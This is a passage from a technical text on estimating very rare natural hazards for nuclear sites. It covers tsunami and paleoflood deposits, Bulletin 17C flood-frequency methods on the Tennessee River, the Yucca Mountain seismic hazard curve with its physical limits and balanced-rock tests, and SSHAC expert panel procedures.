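The five sources that best matched the 1611 deposits had magnitudes of 9.1 to 9.3, but they produced tsunami heights 1.7 to 2.7 times those in the historical evidence. Michiguchi's team traced the mismatch to grain size, which was set for each area to the value that best matched the observed layers. Coarse sand moves less than fine sand, so a huge tsunami carrying coarse sand can leave as thin a layer as a smaller one carrying fine sand.

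The team then added the historical heights and the assumption that the 1611 tsunami left no sand in Lake Harutori in Hokkaido. Sediment in the lake forms one layer a year, and researchers have used these layers to date a tsunami deposit to about 1637. The team rejected every source that would have left sand there in 1611. The best remaining source had a magnitude of 9.0 and gave heights about 1.3 times those observed, which is much closer but still outside the 5% margin that Japanese civil engineers use to judge good agreement.

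The results also depended on where the deposits were. Large earthquakes off Hokkaido scored well when only the Hokkaido deposits were used, and large earthquakes further south scored well when only those from the main island were used. The Jogan group had faced the same difficulty, because the sand they could find lay mostly on one stretch of coast.

### Traces of ancient floods

For rivers, the most useful evidence is the slackwater deposit, fine sand and silt that settle where floodwater slows, such as in caves, under overhanging boulders and at the mouths of side streams. The flood must have risen at least as high as the deposit, since the water covered it. Floodwater can also strip the old soil from the lower part of a hillside, leaving a scour line.

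A place that floods have not reached is just as informative. If a terrace has an undisturbed soil 4,000 years old, no flood in that time can have been high enough to strip or bury it. Geologists call this a non-exceedance bound. It provides the 4,000-year record with no exceedances in the second row of the table above.

Hydrologists convert the height of a flood deposit into a flow by building a hydraulic model of the valley and finding the flow at which the water would reach the deposit. The calculation assumes that the channel has kept its shape, so geologists prefer narrow valleys in solid rock. In a valley with a sandy bed, the same height could mean very different flows before and after the river cut downwards.

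### Thresholds and intervals in Bulletin 17C

The standard US method for estimating flood frequency is Bulletin 17C, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes as *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*. It fits a log-Pearson Type III distribution to the largest flow of each year. The distribution's three parameters are the mean, variance and skew (lopsidedness) of the logarithms of the flows.

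Ancient floods are hard to add to a list of yearly flows because their sizes are uncertain and nobody knows the flows in the years between them. In Bulletin 17C, an analyst can enter a flood as an interval, such as 300,000 to 500,000 cubic feet per second, and give every period a perception threshold, the smallest flood that would have left a record at that time. For example, a high cave records only floods that reach it, so a year with no deposit there counts as a year with a flow below the threshold rather than as missing data.

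The Expected Moments Algorithm fits the curve by starting with a guess. For each year known only to be below the threshold, it uses the average flow below the threshold according to the current curve. It then recalculates the mean, variance and skew, and repeats until the curve stops changing.

### Four thousand years of floods on the Tennessee River

The USGS and the NRC applied this method to the Tennessee River, which has three nuclear plants on its banks. *Improving Flood-Frequency Analysis with a 4,000-Year Record of Flooding* (Harden, O'Connor and colleagues, 2021) describes a search of a rocky gorge just downstream of Chattanooga. The team identified 30 sites and studied the layers at 17 of them. They recognized the river's flood deposits mainly by their mica, because the river carries visible flakes of it from distant mountains while the rocks of the gorge contain only microscopic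 grains. Layers of fallen stones separated the deposits of one flood from those of the next.

The team found eight floods in the last 3,500 to 4,000 years. Two were slightly larger than the greatest flood on record, which reached 459,000 cubic feet (about 13,000 cubic metres) per second in 1867. Another, probably in the mid-to-late 1600s, reached about 1,100,000 cubic feet per second and left deposits nearly 30 feet above the 1867 water level. Another site had no flood deposits, which put an upper limit on the size of the floods.

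Some floods were hard to date. Charcoal in one flood layer gave a date between AD 264 and 425, but luminescence dating, which measures how long sand grains have been buried away from light, gave 3822 to 2922 BC for the same layer. Harden's team accepted the charcoal date because it agreed better with other sites. Radiocarbon dating also could not show whether the largest flood happened in the 1600s or in the 1700s or early 1800s. The team ruled out the historical period because settlers would certainly have recorded such a flood.

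The analysts then set a threshold for each period:

| Period | Smallest flood that would have left a record (cubic feet per second) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 BC to AD 349 | 1,117,000 | Deposits at the highest site |
| AD 350 to 1825 | 459,000 | Deposits at several sites |
| 1826 to 1873 | 280,000 | Written accounts |
| From 1874 | 0 | River gauge |

Harden and colleagues estimated a 1,000-year flow of 450,000 cubic feet per second from the gauge and written accounts alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 380,000–610,000. Adding the four ancient floods that exceeded the thresholds raised the estimate to 540,000 and narrowed the interval by 38%, to 480,000–620,000.

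The team also tested how its interpretations affected the results. Changing the date of the largest flood from 1650 to 1050 made little difference, because the calculation depends on how many floods exceeded a threshold and hardly at all on when they occurred. The flood's size mattered much more: when the team reduced it to 470,000 cubic feet per second, in case the highest deposits had not come from the river, the 1,000-year flow fell to about 490,000.

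The largest flood is hard to reconcile with the fitted curve. One flood of that size in 4,000 years gives a Jeffreys mean of 1.5/4,000, or 3.8e-4 per year, a return period of about 2,700 years. The curve puts the 1,000-year flow at half that size, so for both to be right, the flow must double between the 1,000-year and the 2,700-year flood. Yet four floods exceeded 300,000 cubic feet per second in the 70 years before the dams, so the flow less than doubles between roughly the 20-year and the 1,000-year flood. The river may have had a very rare flood in the 1600s, since the 5th percentile of the Jeffreys estimate is 4.4e-5 per year. Otherwise the largest floods may come from a different kind of storm, and a curve fitted mostly to ordinary years would then understate them. This matters for a nuclear plant because its PSA needs the curve at 1e-4 per year and below.

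The result also describes a river without dams, because Harden's team used only the 62 years of natural flows before regulation began upstream of Chattanooga in 1937. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency (Bulletin 17C)*, a summary from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, states that the method does not cover rivers whose flood flows are appreciably altered by reservoirs, or cases where dam failure must be considered. In 1973, reservoirs kept a flood at Chattanooga to 36.9 feet that would otherwise have reached about 52.4. To estimate the hazard at one of the plants, analysts would still have to work out how the dams would affect a flood far larger than any they have held back, including whether the dams would fail.

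### Missing deposits

A flood can pass over a site without leaving sediment, and roots, animals or ploughing can destroy a thin layer. Two floods a few decades apart may look like one. Harden and colleagues say that these errors mostly lead to undercounting. They also treated deposits of similar age at different sites as one flood unless there was strong evidence against it, and called this conservative because it avoids counting a flood twice. In a safety study, the conservative choice would be to count them separately, because missing a flood makes the estimated frequency too low.

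The effect depends on how deposits go missing. Suppose the true frequency of a damaging flood is 1e-3 per year, so about four would occur in 4,000 years.

| Preservation | Chance that geologists find no trace |
|---|---|
| Every flood leaves a trace | 2% |
| Each flood has a separate 50% chance of leaving one | 14% |
| The site has a 50% chance of having preserved nothing at all | 51% |

In the last case a clean record is almost worthless, and improving it takes evidence from a different kind of site, because more pits at the same site would not help. This is why Harden's team looked at caves, ledges and boulder shelters at many heights. For the same reason, a non-exceedance bound needs independent evidence that the surface is as old as it appears.

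Sometimes no one has seriously looked for evidence of past events. Fujiwara and colleagues report that earthquake research and studies of tsunami deposits since 2011 have overturned scientists' earlier belief that the Ryukyu Trench, southwest of Japan's main islands, did not produce great earthquakes.

### Changes in climate, coast and river

A long record averages over conditions that may no longer apply. *Holocene Thermal Maximum paleofloods improve flood frequency analyses*, a study of the lower Tennessee River, reports six extreme floods going back 5,900 years. The Holocene Thermal Maximum was a relatively warm period across much of the world several thousand years ago. Floods from that time might be a better guide to a warming climate than floods from cooler centuries, or they might reflect storm tracks that will not return. Bulletin 17C does not address this problem, since it excludes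 rivers with changing flood behaviour, according to the ASDSO summary.

The record itself rarely shows whether the rate has changed. At one of Harden's main sites, three of the four floods in about 3,500 years fall in the later half. A change in climate or the loss of older layers could explain this. But if floods arrived at random at a constant rate, at least three of four would still fall in the later half 31% of the time.

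Coasts and rivers also move. On the Sendai Plain, geologists found Jogan sand 4 km or more from the present coast, but only about 3 km from the coast of 869. Measuring from the modern coast would overestimate how far the tsunami ran inland. Michiguchi's team redrew the old shorelines and removed modern structures from their maps, but they could not reconstruct the supply of loose sand in 1611, so they estimated it from published land-use maps.

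### Clusters and regular cycles

Great earthquakes may violate the Jeffreys formula's assumption that events occur independently at a constant rate. Fujiwara and colleagues report earthquakes of about magnitude 8 along the Nankai Trough, off southern Japan, at intervals of 100 to 200 years, but the last two came in 1944 and 1946. Radiocarbon dating could not separate deposits two years apart, so a geologist might count them as one tsunami. If earthquakes cluster, a count also overstates the information in the record, because nine tsunamis in three clusters are closer to three independent events than to nine. A long quiet period may also be only the gap between clusters.

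Earthquakes that recur fairly regularly cause a different error. With an average interval of 150 years, a constant rate gives an 18% chance of an earthquake in any 30-year period. Suppose instead that every interval between 100 and 200 years is equally likely. The chance of an earthquake in the next 30 years is then 5% if 75 years have passed since the last one, and 60% if 150 have. A PSA needs the frequency over the plant's remaining life, so at such a site the long-run average could be several times too high or too low. Most sites have only three or four dated intervals, so geologists can seldom tell which pattern the earthquakes follow.

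## Calculating a seismic hazard curve and limiting its tail: Yucca Mountain

How hard the ground shakes at a building depends on the earthquake's size, its distance, and the rock in between, and it varies widely even between earthquakes of the same size. An engineer therefore could not predict the shaking from a list of the past earthquakes on a fault, even a complete one. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) combines these factors into a hazard curve, which analysts can extend to any frequency, however low. For the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, they extended it until it gave levels of shaking that most seismologists believe are impossible.

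### From faults to a hazard curve

Analysts begin with the sources of earthquakes, which are the mapped faults around the site and the areas where earthquakes occur on faults nobody has mapped. They then estimate how often each source produces earthquakes of each magnitude. For an area, they usually count past earthquakes and fit the Gutenberg-Richter relation

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger. The constant a measures how active the area is. The constant b is usually close to 1, which makes earthquakes about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude. Where a fault ruptures too rarely to count, geologists divide its average yearly movement by its slip in one earthquake. A fault that moves 0.02 millimetres a year and slips 2 metres at a time has one such earthquake every 100,000 years.

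The next step uses a ground-motion model, an equation that seismologists fit to recordings of past earthquakes. It gives the median shaking for a given magnitude, distance and type of ground. Shaking is commonly measured as peak ground acceleration, in units of g (the acceleration of gravity), or peak ground velocity, in metres per second. Recordings scatter roughly lognormally around the median, and one standard deviation typically corresponds to a factor of 1.5 to 2.

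For each possible earthquake, the analyst multiplies its yearly frequency by the chance that it would shake the site harder than some level z. The sum over all sources, magnitudes and distances is the hazard integral:

ν(z) = Σᵢ Nᵢ ∬ P(shaking > z | m, r) fᵢ(m, r) dm dr

Here ν(z) is the annual exceedance frequency, Nᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes from source i, and fᵢ(m, r) is the probability density of their magnitudes m and distances r. The ground-motion model supplies the probability P. Repeating the calculation for many values of z gives the hazard curve.

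Suppose a site has a single source, which produces an earthquake of fixed size and distance with a frequency of 1e-3 per year. The median acceleration at the site is 0.2 g, and the natural logarithm of the acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.65. An acceleration of 1 g is five times the median, or ln(5)/0.65 = 2.48 standard deviations above it. Each earthquake has a 0.66% chance of exceeding 1 g, so the frequency of exceeding 1 g is 1e-3 × 0.0066, or about 7e-6 per year. The table also shows the result for a smaller and a larger standard deviation.

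| Acceleration | Frequency per year, scatter 0.5 | Frequency per year, scatter 0.65 | Frequency per year, scatter 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 g | 3e-5 | 8e-5 | 1.3e-4 |
| above 1 g | 6e-7 | 7e-6 | 2e-5 |
| above 2 g | 2e-9 | 2e-7 | 2e-6 |

The scatter has little effect on the calculated frequency of moderate shaking, but it changes that of 2 g by a factor of 1,000. The lognormal distribution also has no upper limit. With a scatter of 0.65, the calculated acceleration is 3.2 g at 1e-8 per year and keeps rising at lower frequencies, whether or not rock could transmit such shaking.

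Seismologists usually estimate the scatter from recordings at many sites, so it includes differences between sites, such as softer or harder rock, that stay the same from one earthquake to the next. Treating these differences as random makes the scatter too wide for a single site and raises the tail of its hazard curve.

Disagreement about the inputs produces a family of hazard curves, which analysts organise in a logic tree. Each branch is one combination of sources, rates and ground-motion models, and an expert panel usually assigns its weight. Suppose a second model for the same site gives a median of 0.4 g and the panel weights both models equally. The frequency of shaking above 2 g is 2e-7 per year in one model and 6.6e-6 in the other, so the mean is 3.4e-6, 97% of which comes from the higher model.

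### Why the repository needed values down to 1e-8

The US Department of Energy planned to bury spent reactor fuel and other high-level waste in tunnels about 300 metres below the crest of Yucca Mountain. *Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Bechtel SAIC Company, 2005) quotes the federal rule that allowed the safety analysis to leave out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring in 10,000 years. That is a frequency of 1e-8 per year, a hundred times lower than the 1e-6 that analysts typically need for a nuclear power plant.

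*Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) explains why a frequency of once in 100 million years is meaningful for a mountain only about 10 million years old. Earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 to 7 occur on the main nearby faults only once every 50,000 to 100,000 years. One in 10 or 20 of these earthquakes would therefore exceed the shaking level at 1e-6 per year, and one in 1,000 or 2,000 would exceed the level at 1e-8. Analysts can estimate a one-in-ten level from recordings elsewhere, but a one-in-1,000 level depends on the far tail of the scatter in ground motion.

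The department's contractors completed the PSHA in 1998 after three years of work by several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts. (A separate study covered volcanic eruptions through the repository.) Analysts later extended the curves to 1e-8, with these mean results for a hypothetical outcrop of hard rock:

| Annual exceedance frequency | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 3 g | 3 m/s |
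| 1e-7 | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1e-8 | 11 g | 13 m/s |

By comparison, a search of more than 100,000 ground-motion recordings found only one acceleration above 2 g and two velocities above 2 m/s, according to a summary by Hanks and colleagues. The highest velocity was 3.2 m/s, recorded in Taiwan in 1999. The search did not include a vertical acceleration of 4 g recorded in Japan in 2008.

Two features of the 1998 study produced the extreme values. The experts used lognormal scatter with no upper limit, so the shaking kept growing as the frequency fell. They also disagreed widely about shaking close to a large earthquake, of which few recordings existed in the mid-1990s. Their models differed in median and in scatter, and at very low frequencies the models with high medians and wide scatter dominated the mean, as the 0.4 g model does in the example above.

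Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Evaluation of Nevada Test Site Ground Motion and Rock Property Data* (2005) reports that accelerations of about 10 g were widely considered physically impossible, but that there was no generally accepted way to set a limit. The Department of Energy formed a committee in 2003 to look for one, and from 2005 it funded a five-year research programme at $1 million a year.

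### The largest possible earthquake

Rock can hold only a limited amount of stress before it breaks, and it yields if a passing wave strains it too far. Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, used these limits to calculate the strongest shaking that could reach the repository. They simulated a rupture of the Solitario Canyon Fault, at the foot of the mountain, in which the fault released almost all of its stored stress. They looked for the rupture speeds at which waves from every part of the fault would most strongly reinforce one another at the repository.

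The simulated fault slipped 15 metres. The maximum horizontal velocity at repository depth was 4.3 m/s if the rock behaved elastically and 3.6 m/s if it could yield. The 1998 mean curve, adjusted to that depth, reaches 3.6 m/s at about 3e-7 per year, so its values at lower frequencies exceed the calculated limit. The 1998 median curve stays below 3.6 m/s down to 1e-8 per year. The limit for vertical shaking was 5.7 m/s, which is higher than the 1998 values even at 1e-8 per year and so does not constrain them.

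The limit depends on assumptions about the stress in the crust and the friction on a moving fault, which nobody can measure at a depth of several kilometres. Hanks and colleagues report that the most extreme choices would raise the elastic velocities by a third, to about 5.8 m/s horizontally. But the calculation was two-dimensional, as if the fault ran on forever in both directions, and three-dimensional versions gave about 0.6 times the velocity. About 20 scientists ran simplified versions of the earthquake with different computer programs. Their results agreed well, which shows that the programs solved the equations correctly, but the runs all used the same assumptions about stress and friction.

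Real earthquakes are much smaller. In a compilation of 92 historical earthquakes on normal faults, the type found where the crust is stretching, surface slip never exceeded 6 metres. Among 175 prehistoric earthquakes on such faults in the western United States, only two exceeded 6 metres, by no more than half a metre. The 3.6 m/s is therefore a ceiling for an extraordinary earthquake, and the calculation does not estimate how often shaking comes close to it.

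### Unbroken cavities in the rock

Most of the planned tunnels would run through volcanic rock full of lithophysae, cavities that gas bubbles left as the rock cooled 12.8 million years ago. The cavities range from a centimetre to nearly 2 metres across, make up about a fifth of the rock and weaken it. Strong shaking should have cracked the rock between them. Geologists inspected 1,444 cavities along an exploratory tunnel and found none with clear earthquake damage.

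Bechtel SAIC's analysts worked out how much shaking the rock could have survived. They crushed cores 29 centimetres wide and found that the rock typically failed at a shear strain (sideways distortion) of 0.16%, with an uncertainty range of 0.09% to 0.25%. Computer models showed that this failure would leave long fractures joining one cavity to the next. The short cracks in the tunnel walls did not match this pattern, and the analysts attributed them to cooling. They calculated that a ground velocity of about 1.0 to 2.3 m/s would produce the failure strain if the rock softens easily under shaking, and 1.8 to 4.9 m/s if it stays stiff.

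The analysts listed several weaknesses in their work. The tunnels expose a small part of the repository rock, and the geologists who mapped the fractures were not looking for earthquake damage. The samples were small compared with the mountain, and the models simplified both how the rock fractures and how seismic waves pass through it.

A larger difficulty is that the geological record is too short. The analysts argued that shaking stronger than any in the past 12.8 million years was not credible and should be left out of the safety assessment, but they acknowledged that the data could not prove its frequency was below the regulatory cut-off of 1e-8 per year. With no such event in 12.8 million years, the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by 12.8 million, or 2.3e-7 per year, which is 23 times the cut-off. The Jeffreys mean, 0.5 divided by 12.8 million, is 3.9e-8 per year and also above it. The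 rock would have to be 300 million years old to bring the upper limit down to 1e-8.

The analysts replied that the Solitario Canyon Fault has had tens to hundreds of large earthquakes since the rock formed. This does not change the upper limit, because even if one such earthquake in 1,000 exceeds the bound, that may not have happened yet. A better argument for the bound is that faulting was much more active early in the period, so an average over the whole 12.8 million years should overstate today's frequency.

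### Precariously balanced rocks

Erosion sometimes leaves a boulder standing on a base so narrow that moderate shaking would knock it over. If the boulder has stood there for 50,000 years, such shaking has probably not occurred in that time. James Brune of the University of Nevada, Reno, and his colleagues recognised in the 1990s that these boulders could be used to test hazard estimates. They documented about 100 of them on the west face of Yucca Mountain.

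The first step is to measure how easily a rock topples. Early researchers estimated the necessary acceleration from the rock's mass, centre of gravity and points of contact, sometimes with a simple pulling test. Later teams built three-dimensional models from photographs and simulated the rock's response to many earthquake records. A rock starts to tilt when the acceleration is high enough, but a very brief jolt may not tip it over, so the probability of toppling depends on both acceleration and velocity. For three single rocks at Yucca Mountain, this probability was 50% at about 0.5 g even with low velocity, and at lower accelerations when the ground velocity was a few tenths of a metre per second.

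Dating the rock is harder. Cosmic rays produce chlorine-36, a rare form of chlorine, in minerals near an exposed surface, and its concentration shows how long the surface has been exposed. But a boulder's top may have been exposed while the boulder was still part of a cliff, so geologists also sample the ledge beneath it and the faces around it. The top of a rock named Matt Cubed gave an age of 84,000 years and the ledge beneath it 58,000, so Hanks and colleagues estimated that the rock had been fragile for 50,000 to 70,000 years.

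Desert varnish, a thin dark coating that builds up in layers as the climate changes, gave ages of only 12,000 to 17,000 years for the Yucca Mountain rocks. Hanks and colleagues treated these as minimum ages, because varnish can start to form long after a rock becomes unstable.

*Use of Fragile Geologic Structures as Indicators of Unexceeded Ground Motions* (Baker, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) gives a method for comparing a fragile feature with a hazard curve. The method combines the curve with the feature's fragility, as a PSA does for plant equipment, to get a yearly probability of failure p. The chance that the feature survives T years is then about e^(−pT).

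If the rock with cavities softens easily, the 1998 mean curve gives p = 4.5e-6 for it. Over 12.8 million years, that means 58 expected failures and a survival probability of about 1e-25. Baker and colleagues then lower the whole curve until the survival probability is 5%, which here means dividing it by 19. The calculation also shows which level of shaking is most likely to have caused a failure, and the rock's survival tests the curve at that level.

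Hanks and colleagues applied the method to both kinds of evidence, rounding the age of the cavities to 12 million years. The velocities are for repository depth.

| Feature | Years in a fragile state | Velocity it tests best | Reduction in the 1998 mean curve for 5% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Cubed (single rock) | 50,000–70,000 | 0.13 m/s | 21 to 30 times |
| Len (stack of rocks) | 63,000–77,000 | 0.16 m/s | 5 to 7 times |
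| Tripod (stack of rocks) | 60,000–75,000 | 0.22 m/s | 22 to 27 times |
| Nichole (stack of rocks) | 180,000–200,000 or more | 0.31 m/s | 35 to 39 times |
| Cavities, rock softens easily | 12 million | 1.7 m/s | 18 times |
| Cavities, rock stays stiff | 12 million | 2.8 m/s | 2.7 times |

The balanced rocks test the curve at frequencies between about 1e-5 and 2e-4 per year, a range that matters for power plants, and analysts have since used such rocks at an operating plant. For the repository, the rocks provide no direct evidence about shaking at 1e-8 per year, but they suggest that the 1998 ground-motion models overestimated shaking even for ordinary large earthquakes, which casts doubt on the tail as well.

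The required reduction is proportional to the assumed age. If the rocks had been fragile for only 15,000 years, the hazard would need to be reduced by a factor of about 6 for Matt Cubed but only 1.3 for Len. Len would then hardly conflict with the 1998 curve. Rocks also become less stable as they erode. Baker and colleagues tested a rock that needed 5 m/s to topple when it was first exposed 200,000 years ago and needs 0.2 m/s today. The result was almost the same whether the rock weakened steadily or mostly near the end.

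Another objection is that geologists can examine only the rocks that are still standing. If thousands of rocks each had an independent 5% chance of survival, some would be expected to survive. But a strong earthquake shakes the whole slope at once. In simulations with 16 earthquake records representing the 1998 hazard at 1e-5 per year, 13 records toppled most or all of the nine modelled rocks and stacks. The survival of about 100 rocks on one mountainside is therefore hard to explain as luck, although it is weaker evidence than 100 independent survivals would be.

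The boulders on the slopes below the cliffs provide a further check. Underground nuclear tests about 50 kilometres to the north produced shaking of 5 to 10 g, similar to the 1998 values for 1e-7 and 1e-8, and shattered nearby cliffs. One test made a ridge retreat 2 to 4 metres, which would take 200,000 to 400,000 years of normal erosion at Yucca Mountain. Researchers who counted the boulders below Yucca Mountain's crest found only about half as many as 100,000 years of normal erosion should have left. Some boulders may have broken up or been buried, but a violent earthquake in that time should have left a surplus. Explosions are an imperfect comparison for earthquakes because they produce mostly sharp compression waves.

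### Putting the evidence into the curve

The simplest way to use a limit is truncation, which sets the probability of any shaking above it to zero. In the single-source example with a scatter of 0.65, a limit of 2 g would remove the 2e-7 per year frequency of shaking above 2 g but lower the frequency of shaking above 1 g by only 3%. Truncation therefore matters mainly at very low frequencies, where a limit set too low can change a small frequency to zero.

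Some analysts instead cut off the scatter at a fixed number of standard deviations above the median, usually two or three. In the example, a cut at two would make shaking above 0.73 g impossible, and a cut at three would give shaking above 1 g a frequency of 5e-6 per year. Baker and colleagues call such cuts arbitrary because they are relative to a model's prediction, whereas rock strength sets an absolute limit. Recordings also follow the lognormal distribution to at least three standard deviations.

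Analysts can also change the weights in the logic tree. Suppose that the site with two equally weighted models has a rock formation that would break at 1 g and has stood intact for 100,000 years. The probability of the formation surviving that long is 51% under the model with a 0.2 g median and 0.04% under the model with a 0.4 g median. Treating the weights as a prior and updating them leaves the 0.4 g model with a weight of less than 0.1%. The mean frequency above 2 g falls by a factor of 17, from 3.4e-6 to 2e-7 per year, although the formation provides no test of the models above 1 g. The update applies the evidence to the tail only by trusting the shape of each model, and it cannot help if every model in the tree is wrong.

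Baker and colleagues use a fragile feature more directly, to test the finished curve. The 5% threshold is a convention from statistical testing, and they say that 1% or 10% would serve as well. The lowered curve is the highest one that passes the test, so it is not a best estimate. The test can show that a curve is too high but not that it is too low, because any feature would survive if the hazard were zero.

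Better recordings may do more than any limit to explain the 1998 results. By 2008, seismologists had many more measurements close to large earthquakes, and their new models gave lower medians and less scatter. Hanks and colleagues made a simple estimate from 125 of these recordings, assuming one large earthquake every 30,000 years. Adjusted to repository depth, the recordings had a median velocity of 0.125 m/s and a scatter of 0.70. These values imply about 1.4 m/s at 1e-8 per year, compared with nearly 11 m/s on the 1998 mean curve.

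The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the simple estimate leaves out model uncertainty. Hanks and colleagues say the estimate should be compared with the 1998 median curve, which it also falls well below. Only a few of the 125 recordings came from rock sites, and fewer than 5% of the records in such databases come from normal faults like those at Yucca Mountain. Still, the estimate stays below the 3.6 m/s limit at 1e-8 without truncation.

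### The licence application

To support its 2008 licence application to the NRC, the Department of Energy built a computer model of the repository's long-term behaviour, called the total system performance assessment. Bechtel SAIC's 2005 analysis used the unbroken cavities to derive a hazard curve for this model. Because the analysts were unsure of the velocity limit, they prepared eight probability distributions for it, reflecting different assumptions about the rock and the earthquake waves, instead of cutting the curve at a single velocity. They combined each distribution with the original mean curve and averaged the eight results with equal weights.

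The new curve changed how often strong shaking occurred in the model, but not the estimated damage from that shaking. Engineers had already calculated the damage to waste containers and their protective shields using the original, unlimited shaking at frequencies down to 1e-7, although Bechtel SAIC's analysts thought some of it could not occur at the site. The limited curve then kept the performance model from sampling velocities that the analysts considered not credible.

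The balanced rocks and the newer ground-motion models might have lowered the curve further, but nobody carried out a new PSHA. The department moved to withdraw its application in 2010, after the government decided to abandon the site. In 2013, Hanks and colleagues wrote that the repository's future seemed bleak and that no one was planning a new hazard study.

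## Running an expert panel

A hazard study depends on experts when the data are not enough to choose between models. At Yucca Mountain, experts chose the ground-motion models and the unlimited scatter that led to implausible estimates of shaking at 1e-8 per year. The usual way to organise such experts for nuclear sites is the SSHAC process, which the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee drew up after two studies of the same power plants gave very different results.

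### The Livermore and EPRI studies

A major earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. About a century later, the USGS advised the NRC that a similar earthquake could occur elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The NRC commissioned Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the earthquake hazard at the 69 sites with operating nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry, studied most of the same sites.

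Livermore's staff questioned experts individually about earthquake sources and ground motion, then combined the answers. EPRI grouped its earthquake-source experts into teams and had its own analysts weight the ground-motion models.

The Livermore and EPRI studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher. A panel of the US National Research Council reported that the mean frequencies differed by orders of magnitude. The medians were closer, although Livermore's was well above EPRI's at two of the three sites the panel plotted. Livermore's uncertainty range was also much wider.

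Averaging widened the gap between the means, because the highest estimates dominate a mean. If four experts put the frequency of a given level of shaking at 1e-5 per year and a fifth puts it at 1e-3, the fifth estimate accounts for 96% of the mean. One outlying expert can therefore decide whether a plant appears to need strengthening.

A Livermore comparison in 1987 traced the gap to three differences: the smallest earthquake each study counted, the ground-motion models, and a correction for local ground conditions that only Livermore applied. Livermore's researchers later concluded that competent scientists with similar data had chosen such different inputs because the two studies had obtained the experts' judgements in different ways. Once they allowed for this, the means differed only by small factors.

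### What the experts have to represent

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member committee in 1993. Some of those involved wanted it to settle which study was right, but it decided to write a better procedure. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), concluded that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical.

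The committee did not expect experts to agree, and it held that complex questions in the earth sciences have no single correct interpretation. It asked a study to find the range of interpretations that the evidence can support and how much weight each deserves, which specialists call the "center, body and range". For the largest earthquake a fault can produce, for example, an expert might put the centre at magnitude 6.8 and most of the weight between 6.5 and 7.1, with small probabilities out to 6.0 and 7.5. A panel that reports only the 6.8, or only the values its members personally favour, does not meet the committee's request.

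Budnitz and colleagues wanted the distribution to represent the views of the whole informed technical community. The National Research Council panel doubted that experts could assess those views. Under the current guidance, the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the distribution should instead represent the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". This standard is easier to apply because an expert can judge whether the evidence supports a model without knowing how many colleagues believe it.

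The committee also wanted results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence appeared. Frequent large changes would leave plant owners unsure what to build for.

### Proponents, evaluators and reviewers

Budnitz and colleagues blamed many past difficulties on confusion about what experts were supposed to be doing. A SSHAC study therefore gives each participant a defined role:

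- A proponent argues for a particular model, often one that he or she developed.
- A resource expert presents data or explains a method, without arguing for a particular answer.
- An evaluator-integrator questions the proponents and resource experts, judges how well each model fits the evidence, and builds a logic tree with weights.
- A peer reviewer checks that the evaluators considered the full range of models and justified their weights.

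The same person may be a proponent at one meeting and an evaluator at the next, but must keep the two roles apart. As an evaluator, a seismologist who developed a ground-motion model must assess a rival's model as fairly as their own.

For complex studies, the committee strongly recommended participatory review, in which reviewers follow the study from the start. In a late-stage review, reviewers see only the finished report. By then it is hard to tell whether one forceful participant dominated a meeting, and expensive to hold the meeting again.

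### The four levels

The committee defined four levels of study, which rise in complexity and cost.

| Level | Who makes the judgements | How they learn about other views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One evaluator-integrator or a small team | Mainly from published work and existing data |
| 2 | The same | Also by contacting proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | A larger team of evaluator-integrators | By bringing proponents and resource experts together at workshops |
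| 4 | A panel of separate experts or expert teams, led by a facilitator | At workshops and in individual interviews |

A Level 3 study has three formal workshops. At the first, participants identify the questions that matter most to the hazard and the data available to answer them. At the second, proponents present alternative models and challenge one another while the evaluators ask questions. The evaluators then build a preliminary model in working meetings, and analysts use it to calculate trial hazard curves. At the third workshop, the evaluators get feedback on that model. They might learn, for example, that an assumption they hardly discussed accounts for half the hazard, while a fault they debated for days contributes 1%. They revise the model before the analysts run the final calculation.

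The members of a Level 3 team build one model together and share responsibility for it. In a Level 4 study, each expert or small team builds a separate model, and a technical facilitator/integrator (a person or a small group) combines them. The facilitator runs the workshops, interviews the experts and challenges their reasoning, but should not act as a "super-expert" who overrules them. The discussion should be thorough enough that the facilitator can fairly give every expert's model equal weight. If one model still misrepresents the wider community's view, the facilitator may give that model less weight.

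A Level 4 study shows how much the answer depends on the choice of expert, which a single shared model hides. It is also expensive, and the National Research Council panel expected owners to use the full procedure almost exclusively for major critical facilities.

The committee based its guidance on limited experience. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) collects lessons from the first decade of large studies, drawn from workshops with about 40 scientists and engineers. Hanks and colleagues considered interaction among experts the essential element of the process. In its 2018 revision, the NRC strengthened the instructions for Level 3 after many more projects, and added instructions for Levels 1 and 2 that earlier guidance lacked.

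### The NRC's general guidance of 2024

Risk analysts also need judgements on subjects other than earthquakes, such as how often operators make a particular mistake or how often large pipes break. In November 2024 the NRC published general instructions, the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, also known as NUREG-2255. It drew partly on three pilot projects in which experts estimated inputs for risk models. The process has ten steps:

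1. Define the elicitation.
2. Form the expert panel.
3. Develop the project plan.
4. Assemble the data and distribute them.
5. Familiarise the experts with the technical issues and refine those issues.
6. Train the experts and run a pilot.
7. Elicit their judgements.
8. Integrate the individual judgements.
9. Document the process and the results.
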